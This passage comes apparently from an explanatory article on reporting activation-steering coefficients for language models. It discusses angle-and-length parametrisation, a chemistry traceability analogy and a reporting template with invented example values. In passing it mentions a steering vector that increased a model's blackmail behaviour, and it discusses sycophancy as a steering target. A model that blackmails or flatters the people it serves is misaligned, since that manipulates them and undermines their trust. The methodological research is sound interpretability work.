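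The experiments therefore prove that a direction's meaning can change with its length, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary steering vectors. Hewitt doesn't claim that they do, and allows that some directions may be truly linear. Estimating the frequency would require steering with several hundred difference-of-means vectors over a range of coefficients, scoring every answer for many behaviours, and counting the vectors whose main effect changes. Isolated cases are already known. For example, Anthropic's "angry" vector, which came from averaged activations, increased blackmail only at moderate strength.

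A model's response may not change smoothly with the coefficient, which is reason enough for a user to distrust an untested coefficient, even one between two tested values. If the model behaves well at 2 and at 4, its response is most likely smooth between them, but testing 3 takes little effort.

### An angle and a length

Aparin and Gaintseva propose replacing the single coefficient with two numbers, because adding αv changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Let s be the steering vector rescaled to length 1, let r be the activation's original length, and let u be the direction, also of length 1, of the part of the activation at right angles to s. Steering then sets the activation to

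h ← βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

The number γ is the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the steering vector, and β is the factor by which steering scales the activation's length. With β = 1, steering only rotates the activation.

The same coefficient can give different values of γ and β for different tokens. The neutral prompt from before has a projection of 6 and a length of 32, so the part at right angles to the steering vector has a length of √(32² − 6²) = 31.4. A coefficient of 3 raises the projection to 30 and the total length to √(30² + 31.4²) = 43.4, which gives γ = 30/43.4 = 0.69 and β = 43.4/32 = 1.36. For another token with the same projection but a length of 64, the same coefficient gives γ = 0.43 and β = 1.10. To reach γ = 0.5 by adding v, the shorter token would need a coefficient of 1.5 and the longer one 3.8.

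Whether an activation has left the contrast range can also depend on which of the two scales is used. The 95th percentile of the positive examples had a projection of 13.3, which corresponds to γ = 0.42 if those examples all have length 32. The longer token is only just past this endpoint by angle, but its projection is 30, almost twice that of the most extreme example. The angle may predict behaviour better, since classifiers recognised concepts from an activation's direction and not from its length, but no one has tested which endpoint better predicts damage.

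The proposal makes interventions easier to compare between models, since γ doesn't depend on the length of a model's activations. But behaviour still isn't proportional to γ. In the experiments on angle and length, the target score rose up to γ = 0.5 and then fell. Hewitt's vector would also be a problem here, because each of its four lengths turns an activation by a different angle.

Setting γ for every token also removes variation that may be useful, since an ordinary instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at only one layer and tried only four values of β, so they have no rule for choosing β on a new model. For now, the best use of γ and β is to report their averages and spread for an ordinary steered run alongside α.

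### Can a coefficient be traceable?

Chemists have a stricter way of giving numbers a shared meaning. A result has metrological traceability if a documented chain of calibrations, each with a known uncertainty, links it to an agreed reference. For example, a laboratory that reports 5 milligrams of a drug per litre of blood gets that number from a calibration curve. The curve is based on standards that the laboratory prepared from a reference material of certified purity, using a balance calibrated with weights that trace back to the kilogram.

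Uncertainties accumulate along the chain. If the purity is uncertain by 0.5%, the weighing by 0.1% and the volumes by 0.3%, the content of the standards is uncertain by

√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.6%

before the chemist allows for scatter around the calibration curve. According to Hibbert and colleagues, a certified value for a reference material has to come with statements of its uncertainty and its traceability. Two laboratories that have never been in contact can then compare their results.

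A steering coefficient can have a chain like this if we read it as a distance. The coefficient refers to a vector, which is computed from a model and a set of contrast examples, and a researcher can publish the vector, the model and the examples. The examples serve as the reference material. Having a limited number of them adds uncertainty because noise lengthens the vector, by about 6% in the earlier case with 250 texts per class.

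A steering coefficient's unit depends on the two sets of texts used to define it. There is no independent standard unit for a behaviour such as sycophancy, so another researcher's examples would define a different unit. Behaviour scores rely on a judge model, whose link to human ratings can be weak, as Ong and colleagues found when they checked their judge.

Researchers could agree on a common reference set of texts for each behaviour. Suppose the positive and negative texts in a shared set are 10 units apart along laboratory A's steering direction and 6 units apart along laboratory B's. If A's steering vector has length 8 and B's has length 12, a coefficient of 1 adds 0.8 times the gap for A and twice the gap for B. A would need a coefficient of 2.5 to match B's coefficient of 1. The laboratories could use different models, because each would measure the gap in its own model. A shared set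 would make the distances comparable, but each laboratory would still have to measure how steering affects the behaviour.

### A reporting template

A chemist's calibration certificate can describe the procedure and the standards as well as the curve. The template below does the same for a steering coefficient. The example values are invented, and the prompt is the neutral one from the earlier examples.

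| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the weights, numerical precision and prompt format |
| Layer | Output of layer 13 of 32 |
| Positions | Every generated token, but not the prompt |
| Vector | Difference of means from 250 pairs, read at the last token of each response, not rescaled; files published |
| Vector length | 8.0; typical activation 32, leaving out the first token |
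| Coefficient | α = 1.5, which adds 12 units or 0.38 of an activation length; average γ = 0.50, β = 1.13 |
| Contrast range | On new examples: positive mean at 1, 95th percentile at 1.41, most extreme at 1.7; steered activations typically land at 2.0, outside the range |
| Tested range | −2 to 4 in steps of 0.5, on 300 prompts of the intended kind |
| Response curve | Target score at all 13 coefficients; 21% at 0 and 76% at 1.5 |
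| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 71% to 81% at 1.5; log-odds of the behaviour fell on 8% of prompts |
| Checks | Coherence, unfinished answers, a panel of side effects, and ten random vectors of length 12 |

Readers can use the lengths to convert the coefficient into any of the other units. The contrast range and the tested range need separate entries because a coefficient can be outside one and inside the other, as in this example.

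A response curve is incomplete without intervals. Hibbert and colleagues point out that a calibration curve alone doesn't supply a measurement result, because it doesn't show uncertainty. The report also needs the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, because an interval around the average doesn't show that steering can be unreliable or even counterproductive in some cases, as Braun and colleagues note.

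The prompts belong in the report because the effect can be smaller on other prompts. Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject, either politics or language research, and tested them on the other. Where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, its effect on the new one was typically just under half as large.

Recommending a range of coefficients, and stating how much damage it allows for, is also more useful than recommending a single value. When Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point on each ability test, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases. With a limit of 3 points, this happened once, and with 5 points it never did. A reader with a stricter limit than the researcher's can use the response curve and the checks to choose a smaller coefficient.

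A new version of the model, a different prompt format or a change of numerical precision can alter the activations. After any of these changes, the user should measure the lengths again and rerun at least a few points of the sweep.
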